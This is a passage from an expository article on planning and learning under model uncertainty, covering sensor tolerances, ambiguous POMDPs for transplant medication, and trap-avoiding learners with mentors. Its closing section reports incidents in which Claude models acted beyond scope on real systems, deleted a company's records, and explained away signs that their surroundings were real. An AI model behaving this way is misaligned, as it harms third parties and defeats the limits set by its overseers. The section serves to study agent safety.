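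Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. If the rover correctly reads the size as "large", the worst case is a wrong texture reading. If it wrongly reads "small", the worst case is a correct texture reading, because small, angular sand would be safe. A sensor with one fixed error rate can't produce both worst cases. For a loss of 10 per cent, the tolerance is 0.1078 in the sticky version and 0.1006 in the non-sticky version.

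Robust Interval Search provably finds the largest tolerance to within the chosen precision if the worst-case values are exact. Pessimistic iterative planning lacks this guarantee, which is possible here because the policy is fixed and the algorithm searches for only one number. In practice, Kraske and colleagues approximate the worst-case values and leave open how this affects convergence. Their non-sticky program took about half an hour on a RockSample problem that expands to 1.5 million states. The sticky program ran out of memory on versions of the tiger problem that the non-sticky one solved in about a hundredth of a second.

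### The tolerances found

Kraske and colleagues computed non-sticky tolerances for near-optimal policies on three standard problems. One of them, Baby, involves caring for a baby whose crying is an unreliable sign of hunger.

| Acceptable loss of value | Tiger | Baby | RockSample (5 × 5 grid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.141 |
| 25% | 0.015 | 0.141 | 0.706 |
| 45% | 0.026 | 0.262 | 1 |
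| 85% | 0.047 | 0.498 | 1 |

In RockSample, the rover loses only 35 per cent of its reward even with the most misleading sensor that the definition allows, whereas in the tiger problem the agent loses 85 per cent when accuracy falls from 0.85 to about 0.80.

The tiger policy is sensitive because its value is a small difference between larger amounts. At an accuracy of 0.85, opening a door once one side leads by two readings earns about 9.7 from goals and loses 3.0 to the tiger and 2.7 to readings, which leaves 4.0. At 0.80, the loss to the tiger nearly doubles and only 0.6 is left. These figures ignore discounting. A tolerance stated as a percentage of value therefore depends partly on how the designer sets up the rewards. If the agent also received a fixed reward regardless of its actions, the same drop in accuracy would reduce the value by a smaller percentage.

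A cancer-screening example shows the opposite effect. The test misses 20 per cent of early cancers and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy patients. With this test, the policy achieves 98.53 quality-adjusted life years, more than any real patient could expect, so the number is not a clinical estimate. Most of this total comes from years in which the patient waits and stays healthy. The tolerance reaches 1 when the acceptable loss is about 48 years, so even the worst possible test could not reduce the total by more than that.

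Another example compares two policies for inspecting manufactured parts, half of which are faulty. One policy's machine is 99 per cent accurate and the other's is about 90 per cent accurate, but both policies let through about one faulty part in a hundred. The policy for the poorer machine, which presumably measures parts more than once, tolerates much more inaccuracy. Both tolerances approach their maximum when the designer accepts letting through faulty parts equal to half of all parts inspected, because only half are faulty and no sensor could make the result worse.

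In a larger version of the sand problem, the rover can also take a longer route that is always safe. It earns 1 for reaching its target and loses 0.1 for taking the longer route. Kraske and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with the worst sensor within a tolerance of 0.2, which means the designer accepts a 20 per cent loss. When the sand was safe, the rover took the long route more often but still arrived. When the sand was unsafe, the rover drove in and got stuck more often. Under this criterion, getting stuck only means missing the reward of 1. A designer who cares about losing the rover would have to give that outcome a large negative reward or set a separate limit on its probability.

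### What the numbers say about a real sensor

All of these results come from computer models, and the researchers chose the intervals and nominal error rates. The results can show that one policy depends more on its sensor than another, that a policy would fail even if the rest of the model were correct, or how carefully the sensor has to be tested. A technician would need about 51,000 independent test readings to know, with 95 per cent confidence, that an accuracy of about 0.85 is correct to within 0.0031, the tiger tolerance for a 5 per cent loss. The tolerance of 0.047 would require about 220.

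A tolerance gives little information about kinds of failure that the model leaves out. A camera covered in mud may return an image that the observation function treats as impossible, and the controller may have no next node for it. Because the search applies the same δ to every reading, it also doesn't show which error rate matters most, a limitation that Kraske and colleagues acknowledge.

Errors that repeat are a more serious problem. Suppose one sensor in ten at the doors has a dirty lens and is always wrong, while the other nine are always right. A technician who tests many sensors once each will correctly measure an average accuracy of 0.9, as the model assumes. But an agent with a dirty lens always reaches its required lead for the wrong door, whether that lead is two or six. Averaged over all sensors, entering is therefore worth 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 100 = −1. The calculated tolerance of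 0.30 doesn't cover this case, because after one wrong reading from a dirty lens, the next is certain to be wrong, while the model gives that a probability of 0.1, a deviation of 0.9.

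## Medication after a transplant: a rule between optimism and pessimism

After a kidney transplant, doctors adjust the patient's drugs month by month. The test results are sometimes wrong, and the doctors' risk estimates may come from only a few hundred earlier patients. A planner that relies on one set of estimates ignores the chance that they are wrong, and one that always plans for the worst case may be too cautious. Saghafian's *ambiguous POMDP* is a compromise that mixes the worst and best cases over a set of models. He and three colleagues applied it to drugs that protect a new kidney but can cause diabetes.

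### Mixing the worst and best models at every step

The designer lists a finite set of models, each with its own transition and observation probabilities. With t steps left, belief b and discount factor γ, the value is

V_t(b) = max over a of { R(b, a) + γ · [ α · min over m of h(b, a, m) + (1 − α) · max over m of h(b, a, m) ] }

where R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and

h(b, a, m) = Σₒ Pr(o | b, a, m) · V_t₋₁(b′).

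Here b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action a and observation o if model m is right. α is the weight on the worst case, so α = 1 is full pessimism and α = 0 is full optimism, the reverse of Hurwicz's convention.

Saghafian also describes the equation as a game with a biased coin. After each of the agent's actions, someone tosses the coin. With probability α an adversary picks the model for the next step, and otherwise an ally picks it.

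He proves several results about this equation:

- For every α, the update is a contraction with rate γ, so value iteration converges even without a deadline.
- The value never rises as α rises.
- The value may fail to be a convex function of the belief. It is convex if the worst model for each action and step is the same at every belief. This holds if, for each action, one model is less informative than all the others, meaning that its signals amount to another model's signals with noise added. Full optimism needs no such condition.
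- A belief that favours better states has a higher value if rewards rise from worse states to better ones and if, in every model, better states make better next states and better readings relatively more likely.
- In some problems with two actions, the best policy is a threshold. For example, an owner should replace a machine once its likely condition is bad enough. This requires that replacement puts the machine in a known state, as well as conditions like those in the previous point.

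The convexity condition holds at the two doors, because a sensor with accuracy 0.6 is a noisier version of one with accuracy 0.9.

Saghafian also proves a bound on how much an agent can lose by following the mixture instead of the best policy for the true model. The bound shrinks to zero as the models become more alike, but it is very loose. With three states, three observations, a discount factor of 0.9 and no negative rewards, it is smaller than the most the agent could ever earn only if the models agree to within about 0.0002 on the probability of each combination of next state and observation. In his numerical example, some of these probabilities differ by more than 0.2.

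### Who chooses α?

In that example, a central bank sets an inflation target but sees unemployment only through imperfect signals. Saghafian listed three models of how unemployment responds and tried 231 starting beliefs. He then measured how much reward the bank lost, on average, by not knowing the true model. The loss was smallest at α = 0.7, and values from 0.6 to 0.9 did better than either extreme. Full pessimism did better than full optimism. He reports similar patterns in other tests.

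This supports a mixture over the two extremes, but the average treated the models as equally likely to be true. A Bayesian planner that started with those equal chances and learned from the signals would, by definition, have the lowest possible average loss. Tuning α in this way means accepting a prior over the models, and the designer could plan with that prior directly. It is not obvious how to choose α without one.

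A small mistake in α should do little harm. Saghafian goes further and states that, for any α between the extremes, all sufficiently close values give exactly the same policy, but this cannot be true in general. Suppose the agent at the doors can take one more reading, at a penalty of 3. According to his equation, when α is 0.5, the agent should enter at once if its probability for the favoured door is above 0.929. When α is 0.6, the threshold is 0.922. The threshold moves gradually between these values, so even a tiny change in α alters the policy for some beliefs.

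### A drug that protects the kidney and raises blood sugar

*Data-Driven Management of Post-transplant Medications* (Boloori, Saghafian and colleagues, 2020) is about planning treatment for the first year after a kidney transplant. Tacrolimus, an immunosuppressive drug, lowers the risk that the patient's body will reject the kidney, but it can also cause diabetes. Insulin controls blood sugar but is harmful when a patient doesn't need it. Different hospital departments usually prescribe the two drugs, and there was no clear guideline for coordinating them.

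Their model has nine states for a patient whose kidney is working. Each combines a low, medium or high level of tacrolimus in the blood with diabetes, prediabetes or neither. Blood tests identify these states with assumed accuracies of 85 to 90 per cent. Organ rejection and death are two further states, which the doctor always recognises and the patient cannot leave. Each month the doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of tacrolimus, with or without insulin. The aim is to maximise quality-adjusted life expectancy, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year.

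The data came from 407 patients who had transplants at one hospital between 1999 and 2006. The hospital recorded their condition in months 1, 4 and 12, and Boloori and colleagues filled in the other nine months by fitting smooth curves. This is a weak basis for an observation model, because a smooth curve through three points contains little of the random variation needed to estimate how often the tests err.

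They built the set of models in three steps:

1. They used the Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates a model with hidden states from a sequence of observations. They ran it 1,000 times from random starting points and averaged the results.
2. They allowed every model whose probabilities were within a fixed distance of this average, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.05. For a test with two possible results, an estimated accuracy of 0.9 could then be anything from about 0.81 to 0.97.
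3. They drew three models at random from this range, on the condition that one was less informative than the others.

The condition in the third step makes the value function convex and so easier to compute. Boloori and colleagues say they chose 0.05 instead of 0.01 or 0.02 only to make the condition more likely to hold. The range therefore doesn't measure how uncertain the estimates are. Also, the worst of three random models may be much better than the worst model in the range.

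The estimates are probably least reliable for the permanent harms. Boloori (2019), in *Data-Driven Decision-Making for Medications Management Modalities*, reports only six deaths and 33 organ rejections among the 407 patients. The planner has to use these few events to estimate how each of six treatments affects the risk in each group defined by age, sex, blood pressure and other factors.

Doctors may also have chosen doses for reasons that the records don't show. If they gave more tacrolimus to patients who seemed likely to reject the kidney, the data would make high doses look less effective than they are. *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Saghafian, 2023) addresses this problem with a method that learns treatment rules from observational records and allows for several models of how the data arose.

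### More pessimism does not always mean more medicine

Boloori and colleagues computed policies for 22 groups of patients, two for each of eleven risk factors, with α at 0, 0.5 and 1. Raising α had different effects in different groups:

- Among non-white patients, patients aged 50 or over and those with no history of diabetes, the policy used more tacrolimus and more insulin.
- Among men, patients under 50 and those with high blood pressure or a history of diabetes, it used less tacrolimus.
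- Among women, white patients and those with normal blood pressure, it hardly changed.

This makes sense because both drugs can do harm. A low dose of tacrolimus risks rejection and a high dose risks diabetes, and the patient's other risks determine which matters more in the worst case. A doctor therefore can't tell from α alone whether a policy will prescribe more or less medication.

### What the simulations found

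Boloori and colleagues used a computer simulation to compare their policy with four versions of current practice and with an ordinary POMDP planner that used a single model. In all four versions of current practice, doctors treat test results as correct and prescribe high doses of tacrolimus for the first three months. After that, the first version keeps doses highest and the fourth reduces them most. The table shows averages over 15 groups of patients.

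| Compared with | Gain in quality-adjusted life expectancy | Reduction in medical costs |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice, version 1 | 4.58% | 11.57% |
| Current practice, version 2 | 3.46% | 9.73% |
| Current practice, version 3 | 0.83% | 4.23% |
| Current practice, version 4 | 0.79% | 4.01% |
| POMDP with a single model | 0.35% | 1.93% |

The paper's headline figures, 4.58 and 11.57 per cent, are measured against the most intensive version of current practice. The new policy prescribed high-dose tacrolimus 3.7 fewer times a year than that version, and insulin 2.1 more times. The planner with a single model achieved more than nine tenths of the same gain in life expectancy, so most of the benefit came from planning the two drugs together and allowing for test errors, and little came from mixing the worst and best models.

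The mixture added between one and five weeks of quality-adjusted life per patient, depending on the group. For patients under 50, Boloori gives averages of 17.14 years with the mixture and 17.08 with a single model, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.15. The difference is small even within the simulation, which depends on probabilities estimated from the same hospital's records. The results show how α changes prescriptions but not which α is best for patients, because they give only one figure per group for the mixture, not one for each α.

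The results also depend on how the model values each harm. Where Boloori had no published figures for a group, he assumed that diabetes shortens remaining life by 12 years and rejection by 4.5. These values therefore strongly favor avoiding diabetes, even though rejection is the outcome that the model treats as irreversible. Boloori and colleagues varied the values, in some cases giving rejection more weight, and report that their conclusions held.

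### The mixture at the two doors

The door example makes it easier to see when a best-case term becomes dangerous. Suppose first that the agent applies the mixture only to its final choice between entering and retreating. The mixture then produces moderate behaviour, as intended. With accuracy between 0.6 and 0.9 and α at 0.7, the agent enters on a lead of five, one less than the full pessimist requires. If the accuracy is really 0.6, the chance of falling into the pit is about 12 per cent at a lead of five and 8 per cent at six.

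Now suppose the sensor's accuracy may also be 0.5, which would make it useless, and the goal is worth 60 instead of 10. In the worst case, entering is equally likely to yield 60 or −100, so its expected value is −20 however large the lead. In the best case, entering on a lead of two is worth about 58. A full pessimist never enters, but the mixture gives 0.7 · (−20) + 0.3 · 58 ≈ 3.4, so the agent enters even though the chance of the pit may be one half.

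The agent has accepted an even chance of permanent harm with a useless sensor because it could gain a lot with a good one. But only one of these sensors is installed. If it is the useless one, the gain that justified the risk was never available, and the agent can't use what it learns in the pit to choose better next time.

A Bayesian planner would also take some risks of this kind, but it would update the probability that the sensor was good after each reading. Suppose the lead of two comes from eleven readings one way and nine the other, a split that a sensor with accuracy 0.9 would almost never produce. A Bayesian planner that started with a 30 per cent probability that the sensor was good would by then be almost certain that it was useless, and would retreat. The agent using the mixture enters because it still gives the good sensor a weight of 0.3.

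A designer could limit this danger by capping the probability of permanent harm under every model, and using the mixture only to choose among plans that meet the cap. With accuracy between 0.6 and 0.9 and a cap of 10 per cent, the agent would wait for a lead of six whatever the value of α.

### Several steps change what α means

Saghafian's equation applies the weight at every step, not just to the final choice. Suppose the goal is worth 10 again, the accuracy is 0.6 or 0.9, and the agent may take two free readings before it decides. According to the equation, the readings are worth 7.1 if both have accuracy 0.9, 1.4 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. With α at 0.7 and no discounting, the total is

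0.09 · 7.1 + 0.42 · 1.4 + 0.49 · 0 ≈ 1.2.

If the agent weighed the two accuracies only once, the total would be 0.3 · 7.1 ≈ 2.1. The same α therefore gives a more pessimistic result when the agent applies it at each step and needs several good readings to succeed.

The agent becomes more optimistic when harm requires several failures. Suppose ten safety nets hang one below another over the pit, and the agent doesn't know whether each is certain to hold or certain to fail. The equation gives ten failures in a row a weight of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, which is low enough for the agent to jump for a prize of 10, even with a loss of 100 at the bottom. If all ten nets came from the same faulty batch, the agent would certainly fall through. Saghafian acknowledges that an agent with an intermediate α may later want to abandon a plan it made earlier. He suggests restricting α to certain values, including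 0 and 1, or letting the agent adjust it over time.

A more basic problem is that the equation updates the belief with the same model that produces the reading. The agent in the calculation therefore knows that the readings were poor and retreats, which is why two poor readings have a value of 0. A real agent sees only two matching labels. If it trusts them and the accuracy is 0.6, it reaches the goal 36 per cent of the time and the pit 16 per cent of the time, for an average of −12.4. The equation leaves out this loss even at α = 1, so its worst case covers an uninformative sensor but not a misleading one. It would rate a sensor wired backwards, with accuracy 0.1, as just as useful as one with accuracy 0.9.

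The planner that Bovy and colleagues published in 2025 avoids this problem. Because it treats the true model as fixed and hidden, its worst case includes the harm from misleading readings. It has no best-case term, so it doesn't need an α. However, its guarantee still depends on whether the list of models includes one close to the truth.

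## Learning agents and mistakes that cannot be undone

The planners described so far received a model or set of models before they acted, and the proofs that their policies were optimal relied on it. A learning agent has to discover how its world works by acting in it, and it gets evidence only about the actions it takes. This gives optimism an advantage it didn't have in planning.

### Why learners try what they don't know

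An agent faces a machine with two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the agent knows this. Lever B gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that the agent knows only to lie between 0.2 and 0.9. A pessimistic agent assumes the probability for B is 0.2, so it pulls A. This teaches it nothing about B, so it makes the same choice every time. If B's true probability is 0.8, the agent gets on average 0.3 less reward per pull than it would from B.

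An optimist compares A's 0.5 with B's highest plausible value, 0.9, and pulls B. If B yields more than 0.5 on average, the optimist already has the better lever. If B yields only 0.3, the results gradually lower its highest plausible value until it falls below 0.5, and the optimist switches to A. With a standard 95 per cent limit, this takes roughly 40 pulls and loses about 8 in total compared with pulling A from the start. The loss is limited because the optimist tests its estimate of B, whereas a pessimist that wrongly avoids B never discovers its mistake.

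Optimism can help an agent learn even though it gives the agent no reason to seek information. The optimistic robots in earlier examples had no reason to take a second look at a target before walking onto it. Similarly, the optimist at the levers pulls B because it expects a reward, and it gets information as a by-product. This helps it learn only if it can still use the information when it arrives.

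### Guarantees that assume recovery

Theorists usually judge a learner by its *regret*, the reward that a good reference policy would have earned minus the reward that the learner earned. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per step goes to zero. The optimist at the levers meets this standard, because a loss of 8 is negligible when averaged over a million pulls. If lever B could break the machine, a single pull could eliminate all the reward the agent would have earned later, and good play afterwards could not make up for the loss.

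Much of the field rules out irreversible mistakes by assuming an *ergodic* environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that in such an environment "every mistake can be recovered from". Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) list other versions of the assumption in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Some researchers reset the agent to its starting state at regular intervals. Others compare the agent with the reference policy only in the states the agent has reached, so an agent in a trap counts as a success because no policy could do better from there.

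Their "Heaven or Hell" problem shows that some assumption is necessary. One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent has no information about which is which. However it chooses, it ends up in Hell at least half the time in at least one version of the problem. Neither optimism nor pessimism helps, because both actions have the same best case and the same worst case.

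### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter asked what happens to a learner with a strong guarantee in a world that may contain traps. They considered every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that never return to an earlier state. Let V^π(h) be the expected discounted reward of policy π after history h, and V\*(h) the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment,

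V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history grows. This demands less than no regret, because it measures the agent only against what is still possible. An agent at the bottom of a pit satisfies it.

The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, meaning that in the true environment the agent can't reach a situation where it gets nearly the maximum reward forever. Then, for any event, the probability is 1 that it either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent has no recognisable, recurring opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's word, "incapacitated".

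The proof has two parts:

1. Take any short course of action and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If the agent tried that course there only n times, it would fail in another computable environment, one that is identical to the real one except that the next try brings maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart without trying again, so its guarantee forces it to try without end.
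2. If one such course destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving N separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε at 0.001, it is about 37 per cent after 1,000 tries and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't test it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, even if it also thought flying was unlikely.

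The word "incapacitated" is debatable, because an agent that fences off every pit also counts as incapacitated: it can no longer fall in. Few people would call that a loss. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent with no way to destroy itself must have very little power over the world, and point out that mental hospitals restrict even pens. Their reply is plausible for an agent in the open world, but it is an interpretation of the theorem, not part of the proof.

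The theorem covers any learner with this guarantee, not just optimistic ones, and Cohen and colleagues note that simple optimism achieves only a weaker version of the guarantee, in a narrower class of environments. The trouble comes from requiring success in every computable environment, however far-fetched. A Bayesian agent gives far-fetched environments little weight, and may stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and there is an even chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth about 0.59, which is better than ½. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1 in 100. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent sensibly gives up on the second action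 and loses the guarantee.

### A pessimist with a mentor

A pessimistic learner avoids the pit, but on its own it also never finds out about lever B. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, solve this by leaving the exploring to a *mentor*. The mentor is either a person or a policy already known to be safe, and it can choose an action for the agent.

The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a fixed number β. These are its plausible models, and it follows the policy π that solves

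max over π of min over plausible models ν of V^π_ν(h).

A designer makes the agent more pessimistic by raising β. In this illustration, the agent compares a new action with a familiar one that is worth 0.5 under every model:

| Model | Probability | Value of the new action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 |

With β at 0.95, the agent considers only the first three models. The new action's worst value among them is 0.6, so the agent takes it. With β at 0.98, the agent also considers the fourth model and keeps to the familiar action. This agent was inspired by Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 optimistic agent, which takes a maximum over models rather than a minimum.

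To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs. It calculates the value the mentor's policy would have if both models were right, and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the mentor's policy would have a value of 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.6 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.1. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0, a case in which the possibilistic pessimist gave no guidance. A worst-case value of 0 means that every policy open to the agent might earn nothing under some plausible model.

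Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are both among the models, and that actual rewards never fall below some small positive amount. They then prove three main results:

- **Performance.** With probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy is eventually at least as high as that of the mentor's policy, or as close to it as one likes: lim inf [V^β(h) − V^mentor(h)] ≥ 0.
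- **Independence.** With probability 1, the chance that the agent defers to the mentor goes to 0.
- **Respect for precedent.** Let E be an event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent itself never causes E for the first time is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the prior probability of the true environment and c is a positive constant that depends on E.

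The third result holds because the agent's set of models includes, for each event E, a copy of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and then gives 0 reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this copy from the true environment. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the plausible models, and any policy that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore either does something else or asks the mentor. This works even if nobody has described the bad event in advance or knows what it is.

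This is much weaker than optimality. The product c·w is the prior probability of the doom-laden copy. If this is one in a million and the designer wants at most a 1 per cent chance of a first disaster, β must be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest a long initial period under the mentor's control, after which the true environment would be much more probable. But this raises only w. The ratio of the copy's probability to the true environment's, c, keeps its prior value because the two predict the same observations.

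The theorem's guarantee also applies to unprecedented events whether they are good or bad, such as a first cure for a disease or a first explosion. Once an event has happened, even through the mentor's choice, the guarantee no longer covers it, however harmful it is. Every action is new under some description, such as "a left turn at step 5,012", but this doesn't paralyse the agent because the bound doesn't apply to events whose copies have too little prior probability.

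The agent can behave differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and ½ for tails. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. It therefore gets more reward on average than the mentor, but no value of β makes it indistinguishable from a mentor whom people trust.

The performance result compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation, so Plaut and colleagues class it with the guarantees that don't count earlier errors. If the agent has already wrecked the machine, it only has to do as well as the mentor would with the wrecked machine. Only the result about precedent therefore protects against traps. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long any of this takes, and their agent is generally impossible to compute in practice.

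### How much help is enough?

Later work on mentors replaces the set of world-models with a measure of similarity between situations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over its whole life. It never sees the chances, only what the mentor does when asked. The researchers assume *local generalisation*, which means that using the mentor's action from a similar situation raises the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

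Even so, they prove that in general an algorithm must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, including when the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn in a world without catastrophes, the agent's total added risk and its rate of asking both go to 0. The agent asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has seen, so it is cautious without computing a worst case over models.

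Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended this to agents that also have to earn reward. They obtained a no-regret algorithm for environments with infinitely many states and irreversible actions, in which the agent asks for help less and less often. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, they start the agent and the mentor from the same state and let each follow its own path, so regret includes all the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap. The guarantee weakens quickly in more complicated worlds. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on regret over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving constants aside, over a million steps this allows an average regret of about 0.03 per step when n is 1, but 0.53 when n is 10, which rules out very little if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

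### Learning from fixed records

Sometimes an agent can't explore and has to choose a policy from existing records, as Boloori and colleagues did with transplant patients. Optimism then loses its usual justification, because the agent can't correct its mistakes. Around 2020, several researchers concluded that pessimism was the best choice for this setting.

Xiao and colleagues challenged this in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021). They studied the simplest case, a single choice among several actions, where action i appears nᵢ times in the records. No algorithm can guarantee a regret below a constant times

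1/√(smallest nᵢ).

They also found that a family of algorithms matches this limit up to a constant. Each algorithm scores every action by its average result plus or minus an allowance for uncertainty, then picks the action with the highest score. With a suitable allowance, both the pessimistic and optimistic versions are *minimax optimal*.

Suppose two treatments have the same average result, but one has 10,000 records and the other has four. A pessimistic algorithm picks the first, and an optimistic one picks the second. The pessimistic algorithm has the larger regret if the second treatment is really much better, and the optimistic one does if it is much worse. Four records are too few to show which is true, and the two algorithms have about the same worst-case regret. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a well-defined criterion for choosing between such algorithms.

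The tie depends on counting a missed benefit as equal to a harm of the same size. A patient who misses a slightly better drug can often switch later, but one who loses a kidney can't get it back. If the rewards reflect that difference, or if the designer cares about the worst outcome rather than regret, there is again a case for pessimism, but it is based on what is at stake rather than on the data being fixed.

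### Learning a model that is itself imprecise

Most of these guarantees require the true environment to be among the agent's models. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, think this is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because the world is far more complex than the agent. In their framework, each model gives a convex set of probability distributions for each action, and nature may choose from that set in any way, even in response to the agent's past actions. A household robot's model could give precise probabilities for the robot's own movements but only a set of distributions for how people will behave. A model is true if nature always chooses from its sets, so several models can be true at once.

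They measure regret against the *maximin value* of a true model, which is the most the agent could guarantee if it knew that model. Suppose a sensor's accuracy varies from day to day but always lies between 0.8 and 0.9. The models "between 0.6 and 0.9" and "between 0.8 and 0.9" are both true, and an agent with low regret has to do about as well as the second one allows. The agent assumes the worst about what nature does within a model, but in the long run it can't settle for what the most pessimistic true model guarantees.

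For tasks that repeat in episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, whereas the best earlier bound grew as the two-thirds power. Halving the average regret therefore takes four times as many episodes, rather than eight times as many. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and nobody yet knows whether an efficient one can match it. The result also assumes again that mistakes can be undone, because the agent starts afresh in each episode.

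Kosoy's wider research programme, *infra-Bayesianism*, also changes how a pessimist updates its beliefs. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), the agent holds a set of evaluators, each consisting of a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset b. An evaluator values a plan with return f at

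λ · E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent takes the lowest value in the set. When an observation rules out some possible histories, an ordinary Bayesian forgets them. This agent adds what they would have been worth to b.

The two-signal example from the game against nature shows how the offset keeps an agent to its plan. When nature chose once, the pessimist's best plan after signal 2 was to choose action a with probability 0.7. A pessimist that ignored signal 1 would choose it with probability ⅔, abandoning its plan. Under the new rule, the offset includes the value of the signal 1 branch, which depends on nature's choice, so 0.7 remains best. Saghafian's agent could not always keep to its plans.

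Aryal and colleagues call their program the first proof of concept of such a learner. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents in an environment where the probabilities were partly unknowable. So far it handles only *stateless* problems, like the levers, in which an action has no effect on later choices and so cannot be a trap.

### When "simulated" and "real" are both plausible

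In 2026, several AI agents faced a version of this problem in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, covers four cases in which the company's Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, the model deleted a real company's records.

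Anthropic found recklessness and a bias towards explaining away signs that the surroundings were real. It took the outputs that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence that way in its written reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the incident up to a certain point and asked the model how likely it was that its target was real. The model answered 5 per cent, then lowered the figure to 1 to 2 per cent or less when asked why it was going ahead in that case.

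Anthropic doesn't analyse the incidents in terms of optimism and pessimism, and there is no evidence that the models computed any such rule, so the following comparison is an interpretation. Suppose finishing the exercise in a simulation is worth 1, the same action in a real system is worth −C because of the harm it does, and stopping is worth 0.

| Rule | If "real" has probability 5% | If "real" has probability 1% |
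|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | go ahead | go ahead |
| Expected value | stop if C is above 19 | stop if C is above 99 |
| Worst case over both possibilities | stop | stop |
| Cohen and Hutter's rule, β = 0.95 | stop | go ahead |

The last row shows how much a rule's result depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent gives "real" a probability of 5 per cent, "simulated" doesn't exceed the required 0.95, so "real" stays in the plausible set. At 1 per cent, "real" drops out and the pessimist behaves like the optimist. An agent that reasons its way to a lower estimate can therefore get around a pessimistic rule while still following it. A fixed list of possibilities that the agent can't shorten would prevent this, but a strict pessimist would then also refuse to act in every genuine simulation, and its testers would learn nothing about its abilities.

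In some ways, Mythos 5's behaviour resembled the optimistic rule, which goes ahead until the good case is ruled out. At one point in the replay, added signs of reality raised the share of runs in which the model described the target as possibly real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by its original route. However, the optimistic rule doesn't explain why the timing of a reminder mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but 40 per cent of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model carries on because it has already started.

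The comparison doesn't fit the case of another model, Claude Opus 4.7. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and did not question whether it had permission. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

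Having a third option besides going ahead and refusing made a large difference, as it does for Cohen and Hutter's agent. In one of the four incidents, an unreleased research model's assigned target shut down partway through the task. Anthropic reran the case with an added instruction that the model could give a reason and end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the reruns started at the moment the target disappeared, the model ended the task within four turns every time. When they started later, while the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

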